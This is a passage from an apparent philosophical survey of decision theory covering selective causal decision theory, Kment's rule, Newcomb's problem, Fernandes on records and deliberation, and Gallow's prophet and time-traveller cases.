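| A | 100 (cannot happen) | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 (cannot happen) | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 (cannot happen) |

The agent always has a real choice here, because every past allows two options. If she counts all the cells and considers the three pasts equally likely, A is worth about 33 and the others about 7 each. But A is a terrible choice, because anyone who takes it gets nothing, while B and C are both certain to pay 10. Dropping a whole past doesn't solve this, because the agent has to ignore past 1 when she evaluates A but count it when she evaluates B and C.

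### Selective causal decision theory

Sandgren and Williamson's own theory allows this. They introduce it with the example of Simone, who is convinced that the laws of nature are deterministic. Someone offers her a bet on H, a claim about the past in which she has credence 0.99. If H is true, she wins a car worth $10,000, and if it is false, she loses $10. But she has worked out that H and the laws together determine that she won't take the bet. On CDT, betting is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, and refusing is worth $0. Yet she could win the car only if a law were broken, so betting can only lose her $10.

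Sandgren and Williamson think that "If I bet, I would win a car" may well be true, but that it gives Simone no reason to bet, because it is futile to try to bring about something the laws exclude. Their theory, selective causal decision theory, has three steps:

1. For each option, find the dependency hypotheses on which choosing that option would break a law.
2. Ignore those hypotheses when evaluating that option, and rescale the credences in the others so that they add up to 1.
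3. Calculate the option's expected utility as CDT normally does.

Simone ignores H when she evaluates betting, so betting is worth −10 and she should refuse. When Suzie is certain of determinism, raising her arm is worth −1 and leaving it down is worth 1. Ahmed claims that a causal theory must count the excluded outcomes. Sandgren and Williamson answer that a causal decision theorist can use her beliefs about the actual world to select the outcomes, and then use counterfactuals to weigh them. They insist that they exclude an outcome because pursuing it is futile, not because the act is evidence against it.

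Sandgren and Williamson don't settle how sure an agent must be that an outcome is futile, but they find three answers defensible. Suppose Suzie is 99 per cent confident that P determines her to leave her arm down and that its falsehood determines her to raise it. If futility requires certainty, she should count all four outcomes and raise her arm. If it requires only high confidence, she should still leave her arm down, but she has to choose a threshold. If it requires knowledge, the answer depends on other facts about her beliefs, such as how she came to hold them.

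They also want to keep two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, agrees that their theory avoids Ahmed's counterexamples and is suitably compatibilist, but doubts that it recommends two-boxing in every version of the problem. One version looks difficult because the past and the laws guarantee that the oracle succeeds. If the player is certain of this, a full box means she is determined to take one box, and an empty box means she is determined to take two. She should ignore the full box when evaluating two-boxing and the empty box when evaluating one-boxing. Two-boxing is then worth 1,000 and one-boxing 1,000,000.

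With a fallible oracle, the answer depends on how finely the player divides the possibilities. Suppose she is certain that her choice is predetermined but doesn't know which choice it is, and the oracle is 99 per cent reliable. If her states are just "full" and "empty", either act is compatible with either state as far as she knows, so she ignores nothing and takes both boxes. But if her states also specify what she is determined to do, then when she evaluates each option she ignores the half in which she is determined to choose the other. In the states that allow one-boxing, the box is 99 per cent likely to be full, so she should take one box.

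Sandgren and Williamson can reply that only the coarser states are dependency hypotheses, because which act the agent is predetermined to perform makes no difference to what she would get from each act. They make a similar reply to an argument by Ahmed that divides the possibilities by whether the predictor is sure to be right. Using only the coarser states preserves two-boxing with the fallible oracle, but a single state can then contain both histories that allow an option and histories that exclude it.

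### What causal beliefs are for

Kment uses finer states, and reaches them by asking why causation matters to rational choice. Causal decision theorists usually say that people should do whatever can be expected to cause the best results. In Kment's counterexample, you and Mary each have a button. Yours disappears at eight o'clock, and Mary will certainly press hers shortly afterwards. The first press today will cause the world to improve tomorrow, and later presses will do nothing. Mary will therefore cause the improvement if you don't. If you care only that the world improves, you have no reason to press, even though pressing is the only way you can cause an improvement.

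Kment concludes that causal beliefs instead determine what an agent should take as given. Mary's press doesn't depend on what you do, so you should take it as given when deciding how to act. The theory starts from this idea.

A fact is **unaffected** if it isn't causally downstream from the agent's decision and is distinct from her options. The laws of nature are unaffected, and so is the past, unless there is backwards causation. Some future events are also unaffected, such as a lottery draw that the agent has no part in.

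This definition has to distinguish between descriptions that are true in exactly the same worlds. If determinism is true, the laws together with yesterday's state entail tomorrow's state, and the laws together with tomorrow's state entail yesterday's. The two combinations therefore hold in the same worlds, but only the first is unaffected by the agent's decision, because the decision may help to cause tomorrow's state.

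Fixity is the principle that if an agent is certain of an unaffected fact, she should remain certain of it whichever option she supposes. Kment considers it wishful thinking to do otherwise. Suzie is certain that if she raises her arm, yesterday's state and the laws didn't necessitate her leaving it down. This connection is an unaffected fact, so she should remain certain of it, and it rules out winning $10.

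**A better-informed self.** Kment next imagines a perfectly rational version of the agent, with the same options and values, who knows every unaffected fact. The agent doesn't know what this better-informed self knows, but she can estimate how it would value each option. She lists the background states, each a complete way the unaffected facts might be. In Kment's examples, an act and a background state together always settle the outcome. So if she is certain that every background state allows every option, she can calculate

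U(A) = Σ Cr(b) × V(A in b), summed over the background states b.

**Options that a background state excludes.** If background state b rules out A, no possible world contains both, and "V(A in b)" has no meaning. The better-informed self is then in the same position as Pruss's Fred and has no value to pass on. Standard CDT substitutes the value of A in the worlds that come closest to b. Kment objects that in those worlds some fact the better-informed self is certain of is false, which violates Fixity. He proposes that the agent estimate the value of A on the assumption that it has one:

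U(A) = Σ Cr(b | A is allowed) × V(A in b), summed over the background states that allow A.

The agent removes the background states that exclude A, rescales her credences in the others, and calculates A's expected value. She then starts again with her original credences for the next option. Kment says she excludes those states because A has no value in them, and that whether she is free to do A is irrelevant.

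When Suzie is certain of determinism, every background state that allows her to raise her arm also necessitates her raising it. P is false in all these states, so raising her arm is worth −1. By the same reasoning, leaving it down is worth 1.

### A mixture of EDT and CDT

The result for Suzie matches EDT, as it will for any agent who is certain that the unaffected facts determine her choice. For such an agent, those facts allow A if and only if she does A. Assuming that A is allowed is then the same as assuming that she does A, which is how EDT evaluates an option.

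If the agent is certain that the facts her choice doesn't affect leave that choice undetermined, then every background state allows every option. She therefore removes none of these states, and her credences in them are the same whichever act she considers, as in causal decision theory.

In between, Kment proves that the value of an option is a weighted average:

U(A) = w × (EDT value if determined) + (1 − w) × (CDT value if undetermined)

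Here w is the agent's credence that the unaffected facts settle whether she does A, given that they allow A. Suppose a player facing Newcomb's problem thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her choice is predetermined, with either choice equally likely in that case. The unaffected facts allow one-boxing if her choice is undetermined (0.9) or if she is determined to take one box (0.05). So w for one-boxing is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, rather than the unconditional 0.1.

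Suppose also that the oracle is 99 per cent reliable and that the player is 50 per cent confident that the opaque box is full. On EDT, one-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000, while on CDT they are worth 500,000 and 501,000. The weighted averages are:

- One-boxing: 0.053 × 990,000 + 0.947 × 500,000 ≈ 526,000
- Two-boxing: 0.053 × 11,000 + 0.947 × 501,000 ≈ 475,000

She should therefore take one box, even though she is 90 per cent confident that nothing predetermines her choice. EDT favours one-boxing by 979,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by only 1,000, so a small weight on the EDT values is enough to make one-boxing better. With these credences, it is better whenever her credence in predetermination is above about 0.2 per cent. Hardly anyone could rule out predetermination that firmly, so Kment's theory supports two-boxing much less than "a mixture of EDT and CDT" might suggest.

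### The biased coin and the three blackboards

Two of Kment's cases distinguish his rule from its rivals. In the first, someone tossed a coin yesterday, out of Suzie's sight, with a 40 per cent chance of heads and a 60 per cent chance of tails. Suzie is certain of determinism, and the outcome of the toss is no evidence about what she will do. Raising her arm is a bet that P is true or the coin landed heads. Leaving it down is a bet that P is true and the coin landed tails. A winning bet pays $1 and a losing bet pays nothing.

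If Suzie raises her arm, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads. If she leaves it down, P is true, so she wins only if the coin landed tails. On Kment's rule, raising her arm is worth 0.4 and leaving it down is worth 0.6, so she should leave it down. On CDT, with p as her credence in P, raising her arm is worth 0.6p + 0.4 and leaving it down is worth 0.6p, so raising it is better by 0.4 whatever p is.

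Kment argues that selective CDT doesn't help, because each act is compatible with winning and with losing, so neither outcome is futile. This treats the theory as screening whole outcomes. Sandgren and Williamson state it in terms of pairs of an act and a dependency hypothesis, and the calculation then comes out differently. Suppose p is 0.5. There are three dependency hypotheses:

| | Credence | Raising her arm | Leaving it down |
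|---|---|---|---|
| P is true and the coin landed tails | 0.3 | 1 (cannot happen) | 1 |
| The coin landed heads | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| P is false and the coin landed tails | 0.3 | 0 | 0 (cannot happen) |

Ignoring the first row, raising her arm is worth 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Ignoring the last row, leaving it down is worth 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so the advice is still to raise it. The error comes from the middle row, which contains both histories where P is true and histories where it is false. When Suzie evaluates raising her arm, she should drop the histories where P is true, but both groups have the same payoffs and so belong to one dependency hypothesis. Kment's background states separate them. The coarse states that let Sandgren and Williamson recommend two-boxing with a fallible oracle therefore lead to the wrong answer about the coin.

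Kment's second case is less comfortable for his own theory. The scientist is deciding whether to endorse or deny L, and she is in a room with three blackboards. She knows that exactly one of them has a true message, and that a random device selected it with the following chances:

- 60 per cent: L is true, and together with yesterday's state it necessitates that she denies L.
- 10 per cent: L is true, and together with yesterday's state it necessitates that she endorses L.
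- 30 per cent: L is false, the laws are indeterministic, and she has a one in seven chance of endorsing L.

Her credence in L is therefore 0.7, and her act is no evidence about L. But under Kment's rule, she evaluates endorsing L by removing the first message. The other two have credences of 0.1 and 0.3, so the probability that L is true is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. She evaluates denying L by removing the second message, which makes the probability that L is false 0.3/0.9, or 1/3, so she should deny L.

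| | Endorsing L | Denying L |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Kment's rule | 0.25 | 0.33 |

(The figures for CDT assume that if L is false, it would still have been false whatever she did.)

Kment finds this plausible on reflection. If the scientist endorses L, the first message must be false, so the true message is one of the other two. The random device was three times as likely to select the third message as the second, and she cannot influence which it selected. Someone who rejects EDT in Newcomb's problem therefore has no obvious reason to change this ratio when she supposes that she endorses L.

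An opponent might appeal to Ahmed's principle that if an agent must bet on one of two propositions she can't influence, and the payoffs are the same, she should bet on the more probable one. Kment answers with another bet for Suzie, in which she bets on P by raising her arm and against P by leaving it down. If she thinks P is more likely than not, the principle requires her to raise her arm. But raising it guarantees that P is false, so she would be certain to lose. She would also lose by leaving it down, so she has no reason to prefer either bet. Kment would amend the principle so that the agent compares the probability of each proposition given that the unaffected facts allow her to bet on it.

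This refutes the principle in its general form, but the blackboard example is still awkward for Kment. After the scientist denies L, she will still be 70 per cent confident that L is true and that what she just said is false, and she knew this before she spoke. Kment's rule avoids certain losses in Ahmed's original cases, but it doesn't always let people assert what they have good reason to believe, and EDT does better on this point.

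### Dominance and a sudden jump

On Kment's theory, the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on how confident the player is that unaffected facts determine her choice. If she is certain that they do, she should take one box, even if the oracle sometimes makes mistakes. If she is certain that they don't, she should take both. If she is unsure, what she should do depends on the weighted average.

Kment therefore has to reject the dominance argument, at least in the form that applies to every version of the problem. He points out that, by the same argument, Suzie should raise her arm. His replacement adds the condition that the agent's credence in each state must stay the same when she assumes that the unaffected facts allow either option. A player who is certain that her choice is undetermined meets this condition and can use dominance reasoning. If she is certain that it is predetermined, she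 doesn't meet it, because a past that allows one-boxing very probably led the oracle to fill the box.

The argument from the player who sees into the opaque box has a similar weakness. If her choice is predetermined and she knew every fact that it does not affect, not just the contents of the box, she would know which option was impossible. She would then have no value to assign to that option.

Seidenfeld and Ahmed have both objected that theories of this kind give too much weight to a tiny difference. Suppose the oracle is 99 per cent reliable, the player is 50 per cent confident that the box is full, and she is certain that the unaffected facts give one of her options a chance of 0.9999 without necessitating it. On Kment's rule, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. These values stay the same however close that chance gets to 1. But if she becomes certain that the unaffected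 facts determine her choice, the values jump to 990,000 and 11,000.

Kment replies that the player's credence that the box is full jumps too. When the choice is only almost determined, every background state allows both options, so the credence is 0.5 when evaluating either one. When the choice is fully determined, this credence becomes 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing. The utilities depend on these credences, so it is no surprise that the utilities jump as well.

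This explains where the jump comes from, but an opponent can reject the rule that produces it. A better defence is that people rarely go from being certain of one hypothesis to being certain of another. If the player divides her credence between "almost determined" and "determined", the values change smoothly. At a 50 per cent credence in each, one-boxing is worth about 663,000 and two-boxing about 338,000. It is still hard to justify the importance of the difference between a chance of 0.9999 and necessity, because in both cases the player's choice is excellent evidence about which way the unaffected facts incline her. Causal decision theorists who think such evidence is irrelevant when the chance is 0.9999 have to explain why it should matter when the choice is determined.

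### The price of Kment's solution

Kment's rule is one way of giving up unconditional two-boxing, which is one of Solomon's three ways out. If a history excludes an act, the rule gives that combination no weight and divides its weight among the remaining histories in proportion to the agent's credences. The rule doesn't assume that the choice is undetermined, as the bet on determinism shows, and it doesn't count impossible outcomes.

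The drawback depends on how the rule divides up the weight. Another rule might move the weight only to histories with the same prediction, so that the probability of a full box was the same for both options. The player would then always take both boxes. But if she were certain that the past guaranteed the oracle's success, she would have ruled out every history that combined a full box with two-boxing, and the rule would have to give weight to one of them. In Suzie's original bet, this rule couldn't work, because no possible history makes P true and allows her to raise her arm.

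Kment would describe this drawback differently. He keeps the idea that first made two-boxing attractive, that an agent should take as given whatever her decision doesn't affect, and denies only that it supports two-boxing in every case. A defender could add that people who find two-boxing obvious probably imagine a player whose past leaves both acts possible. But the usual argument for two-boxing relies only on the fact that the contents of the box are already settled, so it applies whether or not the choice is predetermined. On Kment's theory, a player who accepts that the contents are settled may still have to take one box because she has a small doubt about what else is settled.

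## Why the past usually counts as closed

Under Kment's rule, a player facing Newcomb's problem may have to revise her view of what the oracle did yesterday each time she considers a different option. People seldom do this. They generally deliberate about what will happen and treat the past as closed. Ted, for example, considers the goal he might miss, not the state of the world in 1900.

Determinism can't explain why the past usually counts as closed and the future as open, because it links a choice to the future as firmly as to the past. Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, gives the example of 26 billiard balls bouncing off one another without friction. Given the positions and velocities of all the balls at one time, Newton's laws yield their positions and velocities at any other time, earlier or later.

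An obvious explanation is that causes come before their effects, so Ted's choice can influence only the future. CDT normally takes this for granted. Fernandes tries to explain it, starting from the evidence people have when they deliberate.

### Records

The philosopher of physics David Albert explains what people know about the past in terms of records. A record is a present, local state of affairs from which someone can reliably infer what happened at another time, without tracing the events in between. For example, Fernandes remembers getting a toy dog on her fifth birthday. She can infer from this memory that she got the dog, even if she has no idea what has happened to it since. She may also expect her nephew to get a toy turtle on his fifth birthday, but she has no record of that future event, so she has to reason forward from the turtle in the shop through her plans to buy it, keep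 it and give it to him.

Albert traces this asymmetry to entropy, roughly a measure of a physical system's disorder. The universe began with very low entropy, and no similar condition constrains its end. If we didn't assume this orderly beginning, we would infer from the laws of physics and the present state of the world that the past was more disordered, and that most of what people seem to remember never happened. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020) note in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* that a memory must also start in a known, low-entropy state to store information reliably.

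Mathias Frisch and Brad Weslake doubt that a low-entropy beginning is enough to explain all reliable reasoning about the past. Fernandes agrees that Albert hasn't shown this, but needs only the weaker claim that records require such a beginning. That claim is enough to explain why there can be records of the past but not of the future.

On Fernandes's account, reasonable deliberation has two requirements:

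- the agent's evidence must leave open what she will decide; and
- her decision must be good evidence about the thing she is deciding.

The first requirement resembles Levi's claim that certainty closes options. If Ted remembers fetching a beer at half-time, he can't reasonably deliberate about whether to have fetched it. He has nothing like a memory of his next trip to the fridge, so he can only predict it from his habits and desires, which is often difficult. Fernandes borrows Richard Holton's example of a firefighter who feels the heat of the floor in a burning building. To predict whether he will leave, he would have to consider his values, the danger to his team and the chance of saving the building, which is most of what deciding involves.

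Memory also explains why deliberation comes before a decision and not after it. Once Ted has decided, he remembers what he decided, so the question is closed.

The second requirement is needed because people forget things. Suppose Ted has no idea whether he had a beer on a particular Saturday last year. He still can't deliberate about whether he had one, because nothing he decides now is evidence about what he did then.

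### When part of the past is unknown

Some present decisions seem to be evidence about an unknown past. Fernandes describes Tamsin, who leaves home at half past eight each morning and usually takes an umbrella if there were storm clouds at eight. Her flatmate Tod has noticed this, and works out what the weather was like from whether she takes the umbrella. One morning he explains this to Tamsin while she is still deciding. She doesn't like rain, so she decides to leave the umbrella at home.

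Tamsin is mistaken to think she can use the umbrella to choose the earlier weather, and Fernandes explains why by considering two cases. If she has seen the sky, her evidence already settles whether there were clouds, so she can't deliberate in order to bring about a cloudless sky. If she hasn't seen the sky or heard a forecast, there is no reason to expect her decision to match the weather, because the match depended on her having that information. Tod also shouldn't draw any conclusion from her decision that morning.

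Fernandes also uses the agent's evidence to determine what to hold fixed when supposing a different act. Applied to choices, this gives an evidential rule:

- Hold fixed everything, past or future, that the agent's evidence settles independently of her decision.
- Let other things vary with the act if deciding on it would be evidence about them.

Lewis's account instead holds the whole past fixed, including parts the agent knows nothing about. The two approaches agree about Tamsin if she hasn't seen the sky. In that case her decision gives her no evidence about the clouds, so her credences about them should be the same whichever act she supposes.

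They seem to disagree about a pianist whom Frisch describes. She reaches a point where she can play either a first ending, which leads back into a repeat, or a second ending, which finishes the piece. She can't remember whether she has already played the repeat, and there is no other record of it. But she is a reliable player, so her choice of ending is evidence about what she has played.

Suppose, for illustration, that having already played the repeat is worth 10 to her, playing the first ending now is worth 1, and her choice of ending matches what she has already played 95 per cent of the time. Let q be her credence that she has already played the repeat. If she holds the past fixed, the first ending is worth 10q + 1 and the second is worth 10q, so she should play the first. If she lets the unknown past vary with her choice, the first ending is worth 0.05 × 10 + 1 = 1.5 and the second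 is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so she should play the second.

Albert replies that influencing the past would gain the pianist nothing that she couldn't get by influencing the present. Fernandes objects that Albert considers only future benefits, and the pianist might care about the past itself, perhaps because she would rather have spent less time bored at the piano. Fernandes instead replies that the pianist could never check whether she had influenced the past, because her choice is the only record of it.

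That reply doesn't cover another case, in which an expert swats at a fly whenever one appears and a tiny device records where the fly was. Fernandes applies the reasoning about Tamsin again. Either the expert has evidence that settles what he will do, or there is no reason to expect his decision to match the fly's position. Likewise, if the pianist chooses the second ending to get the 10, she is no longer just responding to the music, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't apply. If her choice isn't evidence about the past, both approaches recommend the first ending.

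This reply doesn't work for Suzie's bet on the past. Suzie has no evidence about P apart from her decision. If she leaves her arm down, P is true whatever her reasons were, because determinism guarantees the match. So under the evidential rule, P varies with her act and CDT recommends leaving her arm down instead of raising it.

The evidential rule gives the more popular answer, but it has a drawback. Fernandes holds that A is a cause of B if and only if deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence for B. By that standard, Suzie's act seems to cause a fact about the past, a consequence Ahmed found hard to accept in the agency theory of causation. Fernandes's account can tolerate some exceptions because it aims to explain the direction of causation only in realistic cases.

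### Price's argument about undermining

Fernandes's treatment of Tamsin develops an argument by Huw Price about Gina, who would enjoy smoking but would hate to get cancer. In her world, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking doesn't cause cancer. Her decision therefore has the same structure as the one about stroking the kitten, and EDT seems to advise her not to smoke.

As Fernandes reports it, Price's argument runs as follows:

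1. Suppose Gina decides not to smoke because abstaining is evidence that she lacks the gene.
2. This reasoning then explains why she abstains, in competition with any explanation that involves the gene.
3. So her abstaining is no longer good evidence about the gene.
4. So she has lost her reason for abstaining, and she may as well smoke.

Price also uses the argument to explain why people can't choose the past. Deliberation comes between earlier conditions and the act, so it can break the connection between them, but it doesn't come between the act and its later effects. Ted's deliberation may stop his act from being evidence about his upbringing, but if he goes to the fridge, he will still probably get a beer.

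The second step is the weak point, because Gina may not know all the causes of her reasoning. Suppose people without the gene are more likely to be persuaded by an argument for abstaining. The gene would then affect Gina's choice partly through her reasoning, so her reasoning would not be a competing explanation. Her decision would still be evidence about the gene, even if she made it for exactly the reason Price describes.

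A related reply, known as the "tickle defence", applies Eells and Jeffrey's argument about self-knowledge to Gina, assuming that the gene affects smoking through a desire she can notice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all people crave cigarettes. Ninety per cent of them smoke, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Eighty per cent of people with the craving have the gene, compared with 10 per cent of people without it, and within each group smokers and non-smokers have the gene equally often. Gina's credence that she has the gene should then be:

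| What Gina knows | Supposing she smokes | Supposing she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She has the craving | 80% | 80% |
| She doesn't have the craving | 10% | 10% |
| Nothing about the craving | 73% | 17% |

If Gina knows whether she has the craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene. But Skyrms and Lewis objected that people may not know their own desires that well. Gina might feel a tickle in her throat without recognising it as a desire to smoke. She would then be in the last row, and EDT would still give her a reason to abstain.

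Fernandes replies that evidence doesn't depend on how the agent interprets it. Puddles are evidence of rain even for someone who has never connected the two, and Gina's tickle is evidence of the gene even if she misunderstands it. This reply may help explain the direction of causation, but Gina still can't base her decision on evidence she doesn't recognise.

Counting unrecognised desires as part of Gina's evidence also risks closing the future. They might settle what she will decide, and then she couldn't reasonably deliberate about smoking. Fernandes answers that nobody could work out a decision from such states, and that deliberation can change them. Gina might notice her desire growing stronger, recoil from it and decide not to smoke. Fernandes admits that this is only a partial answer. Gina's evidence has to include enough to break the link between her choice and the gene, but not so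 much that it settles the choice.

Fernandes also objects that Price's second step relies on one causal explanation competing with another, so using it to explain why causes come before effects would be circular. The step also assumes that deliberation comes before action, an order that Fernandes explains by the asymmetry of memory.

The argument doesn't apply to an infallible oracle in Newcomb's problem, since the oracle's prediction matches the player's choice however she reasons. Fernandes describes Price's 2012 response as that of a "no-boxer". On this view, such a strong correlation means the player's choice influences the earlier prediction, so a Newcomb's problem without backwards causation is impossible. CDT would then recommend taking one box.

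### News from the future

In the real world, we have records only of the past and can affect only the future, so it is hard to tell whether the past counts as closed because we have records of it or because we can't affect it. Philosophers separate these explanations by imagining someone with records of the future. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* discusses a prophet who perceives future events as other people remember past ones. Those later events cause her prophecies, whereas the oracle in Newcomb's problem predicts a choice from conditions that exist beforehand.

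In Gallow's first example, it is Christmas Eve, and Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on one of the gifts, and your choice has no effect on who gets what. The prophet tells you that the gift you will put the sticker on contains the toy.

It seems obvious that you should put the sticker on your own gift. If you hold the prophecy fixed, moving the sticker moves the toy. The prophecy is part of the causal past of your choice, which might be a reason to hold it fixed. But Gallow points out that you can't hold all of that past fixed, because it includes the choice itself. Your choice helps to cause the prophecy, and the prophecy may influence your choice.

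Gallow instead treats your choice as an intervention, ignoring what caused it. If Santa put the toy in your gift, it would still be there even if you put the sticker on your sister's. But the prophet would then very probably have told you that the gift with the sticker contained coal (Gallow 2021, an earlier draft of *Decision and Foreknowledge*). What Santa did is closed and what the prophet said is open, although both are in the past. On CDT, it makes no difference where you put the sticker.

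Under the evidential rule, the prophecy instead stays fixed, because it is evidence you have whatever you decide, and the contents of the gifts vary with your choice. CDT combined with this rule recommends putting the sticker on your own gift. According to Gallow's draft, Price accepts the corresponding causal claim that putting the sticker there causes Santa to have given you the toy.

Gallow supports the other answer by imagining that your sister has to pay $90 to put the sticker on her gift. If you could see whether she already had the toy or the coal, you would think she was wasting her money in either case. This is the argument from the better-informed observer that supports two-boxing, so it is unlikely to persuade a one-boxer.

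Three further cases concern events that are still to come:

- **The fair coin.** You can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads. The prophet says that it will land tails.
- **The two coins.** You must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two thirds of the time, or a white coin, which lands tails two thirds of the time. If you flip the black one, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white one, you win and lose nothing. The prophet says that the coin you flip will land tails.
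- **The armour.** You are going into battle and could spend your savings on armour. Your chance of surviving is 90 per cent with it and 10 per cent without it. Survival is worth 10 to you and your savings are worth 1. The prophet says that you will survive.

Your bet has no influence on how the fair coin lands, so Gallow holds the result fixed. Betting is then certain to lose $50, and CDT recommends refusing. If you instead used the coin's 50 per cent chance of heads, betting would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, and CDT would recommend a bet you knew you would lose.

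In the two-coin case, let c be your act credence for flipping the black coin. If you flip it, you lose $90. If you flip the white coin, the prophecy was about the white coin, and flipping the black one would have been worth (2/3) × 90 − (1/3) × 90 = $30. So on CDT, flipping the black coin is worth −90c + 30(1 − c) = 30 − 120c, which makes it better than flipping the white coin when c is below 25 per cent and worse when c is above it. As in Death in Damascus, becoming more confident that you will take an option makes it look worse.

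The armour has the opposite effect. If c is your credence that you will buy it, buying is worth 9 + c and not buying is worth 11 − 9c. Buying is better if you are more than 20 per cent confident that you will buy, so CDT favours whichever option you are already confident of taking. Gallow thinks CDT is at fault because its advice depends on such predictions, but that this fault has nothing to do with prophets.

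The evidential rule gives simpler advice in these cases:

| | What stays fixed on the evidential rule | Advice from CDT with this rule | Advice from CDT on Gallow's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | It lands tails | Refuse the bet | Refuse the bet |
| Two coins | The coin you flip lands tails | Flip the white coin | Depends on c |
| Armour | You survive | Don't buy | Depends on c |

Gallow would call the evidential rule's advice about the armour fatalistic. You know you will survive, but not that you will survive whatever you do. If you buy the armour and live, it very probably saved your life.

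A defender of the evidential rule can correctly answer that everyone who hears a true prophecy of survival and keeps her savings ends up with both her life and the money. But someone who would refuse the armour whatever the prophet said has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving, so she is unlikely to hear that she will live.

### A traveller with tomorrow's newspaper

A time traveller can carry records of her own future. Suppose a woman travels back to 1920 with a newspaper describing a fire that will destroy a theatre that night. She could raise the alarm, which normally has a 90 per cent chance of saving a building. Suppose, with invented values, that saving the theatre is worth 10 to her and raising the alarm costs her 1. She is certain that the newspaper is right. What CDT recommends depends on what she holds fixed:

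- If she holds fixed everything before her choice and lets the future vary, raising the alarm is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so she should raise it.
- On the evidential rule, the fire stays fixed because her newspaper is evidence of it whatever she decides. Raising the alarm is worth −1, so she shouldn't bother.
- On Gallow's account, the fire isn't fixed, because the alarm could influence it. If c is her credence that she will raise the alarm, raising it is worth −1 × c + 8(1 − c) = 8 − 9c. She should raise it only if c is below 8/9.

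The first method is hard to defend here. It keeps the newspaper in her bag, because she brought it with her before she chose, but lets the theatre survive, even though the fire caused the newspaper's report. Once causes can come after their effects, holding the past fixed no longer means holding fixed what the agent can't influence.

David Lewis argued that time travellers keep their ordinary abilities. On his view, the woman can save the theatre, since her voice works and people would listen, although some everyday accident will in fact prevent her. On the evidential rule, it is false that she would succeed if she tried, so in that sense she can't. She may still be able to deliberate about shouting, because the newspaper doesn't settle whether she shouts.

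Now suppose the newspaper also has a photograph of her in the crowd and reports that she watched the fire in silence. This gives her a record of her own act. By Fernandes's first requirement, she can't reasonably deliberate about raising the alarm, even though she hasn't made the choice yet. If she lost the newspaper and forgot what it said, she could deliberate again.

Gallow reaches a different conclusion about a similar case, in which you can have either $1 or $100 and a prophet says that you will take the $1. Gallow thinks you should take the $100. As you become inclined to take it, you gain evidence that the prophet was wrong or that you have misremembered what she said, so you shouldn't take the prophecy for granted. Gallow compares this to someone who knows he will sleep through an important meeting but can't use that knowledge to justify staying in bed, since he has it only because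 he is going to stay there.

Gallow's draft uses a variation of this case to argue against Reuben Stern's rule, which holds foreknowledge fixed when the agent supposes an act. If the prophet says you will take the $100, then to evaluate taking the $1 you have to suppose that you take only the $1 and also take the $100. It is unclear what would happen if both were true, so the rule may not assign any value to taking the $1.

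The disagreement is smaller if being certain of something only means treating it as settled, in Pereboom's sense, because what an agent treats as settled can depend on the stakes. The traveller might reasonably ignore the chance that the newspaper is mistaken when deciding where to stand, but take it seriously when people are inside the theatre.

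## Self-models that leave out the agent's own history

When the time traveller loses her newspaper and forgets what it said, she can deliberate about raising the alarm again. The fire will still happen and she will still watch it in silence, but she no longer knows this. Ordinary choices might be open for a similar reason. Ted has neither a newspaper from tomorrow nor a complete account of the genes, upbringing and earlier Saturdays that made him someone who fetches a beer during a match.

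This suggests an explanation of why choices seem open. It concerns an agent's self-model, meaning the agent's representation of itself, which it uses to predict or plan its own behaviour. The explanation has three parts:

1. A self-model without the history that formed the agent lacks the premises from which the agent could derive its choice.
2. Several options therefore stay epistemically possible for the agent.
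3. The sense of openness, meaning the appearance that more than one course of action is available, consists in this or comes from it.

We can call this the omission claim. It is about what the agent doesn't know. Deleting an arrow in a causal graph is different, because an agent can do that while knowing exactly what causes her choice.

### Spinoza on ignorance of causes

The idea is at least as old as the seventeenth century. In the *Ethics*, Spinoza starts from the premises that people are born ignorant of the causes of things, and that they all seek their own advantage and are conscious of wanting it. He infers that people think themselves free because they are aware of their desires but not of what disposes them to desire. His examples include an infant who wants milk, an angry child who wants to run away, and a drunk who says things he would keep to himself when sober. In a letter of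 1674, he imagines a moving stone that can think. If it were aware only of its own effort to keep moving, it would believe that it kept moving because it wanted to.

Spinoza also explains why people don't notice what they are missing. When they ask why someone did something, they look for a purpose and stop asking once they find one. Ted can explain his trip to the fridge by his thirst, so he has no reason to ask how he came to like beer.

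These examples don't fully support the omission claim. The stone considers only continuing to move, and the infant isn't weighing milk against anything else. Ignorance of causes may explain why they think their behaviour originates with them, but not why two or more options would seem available. To explain that, the omission claim needs the further premise that the agent's ignorance stops it from working out which option it will choose.

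### Whether the missing premises are about history

If determinism is true, Ted's choice follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world in 1900. It also follows from the laws and the state of the world at kick-off, including the exact state of his brain. With enough information about the present, he could derive his choice without knowing anything about how he came to be that way. Similarly, the program in the five-and-ten problem can use its own source code to prove which note it will take, without knowing who wrote the code or why.

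Leaving out an agent's history doesn't guarantee that its options stay open. A defender of the omission claim can correctly reply that people know as little about the present state of their brains as about their formative history. But then their options stay open because they lack premises of every kind, and history has no special role.

An agent can also predict her choices from her habits instead of her history. Suppose Anna remembers nothing from before last year, but her diary shows that she drank coffee on 364 of the last 365 mornings. She knows nothing about what formed her tastes, yet she can be more than 99 per cent confident that she will have coffee today. Tea is still epistemically possible for her, because the diary doesn't make her certain. If some other habit were so regular that she became certain of her next choice, the alternative would no longer be epistemically possible,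 even though her self-model would leave out just as much of her history.

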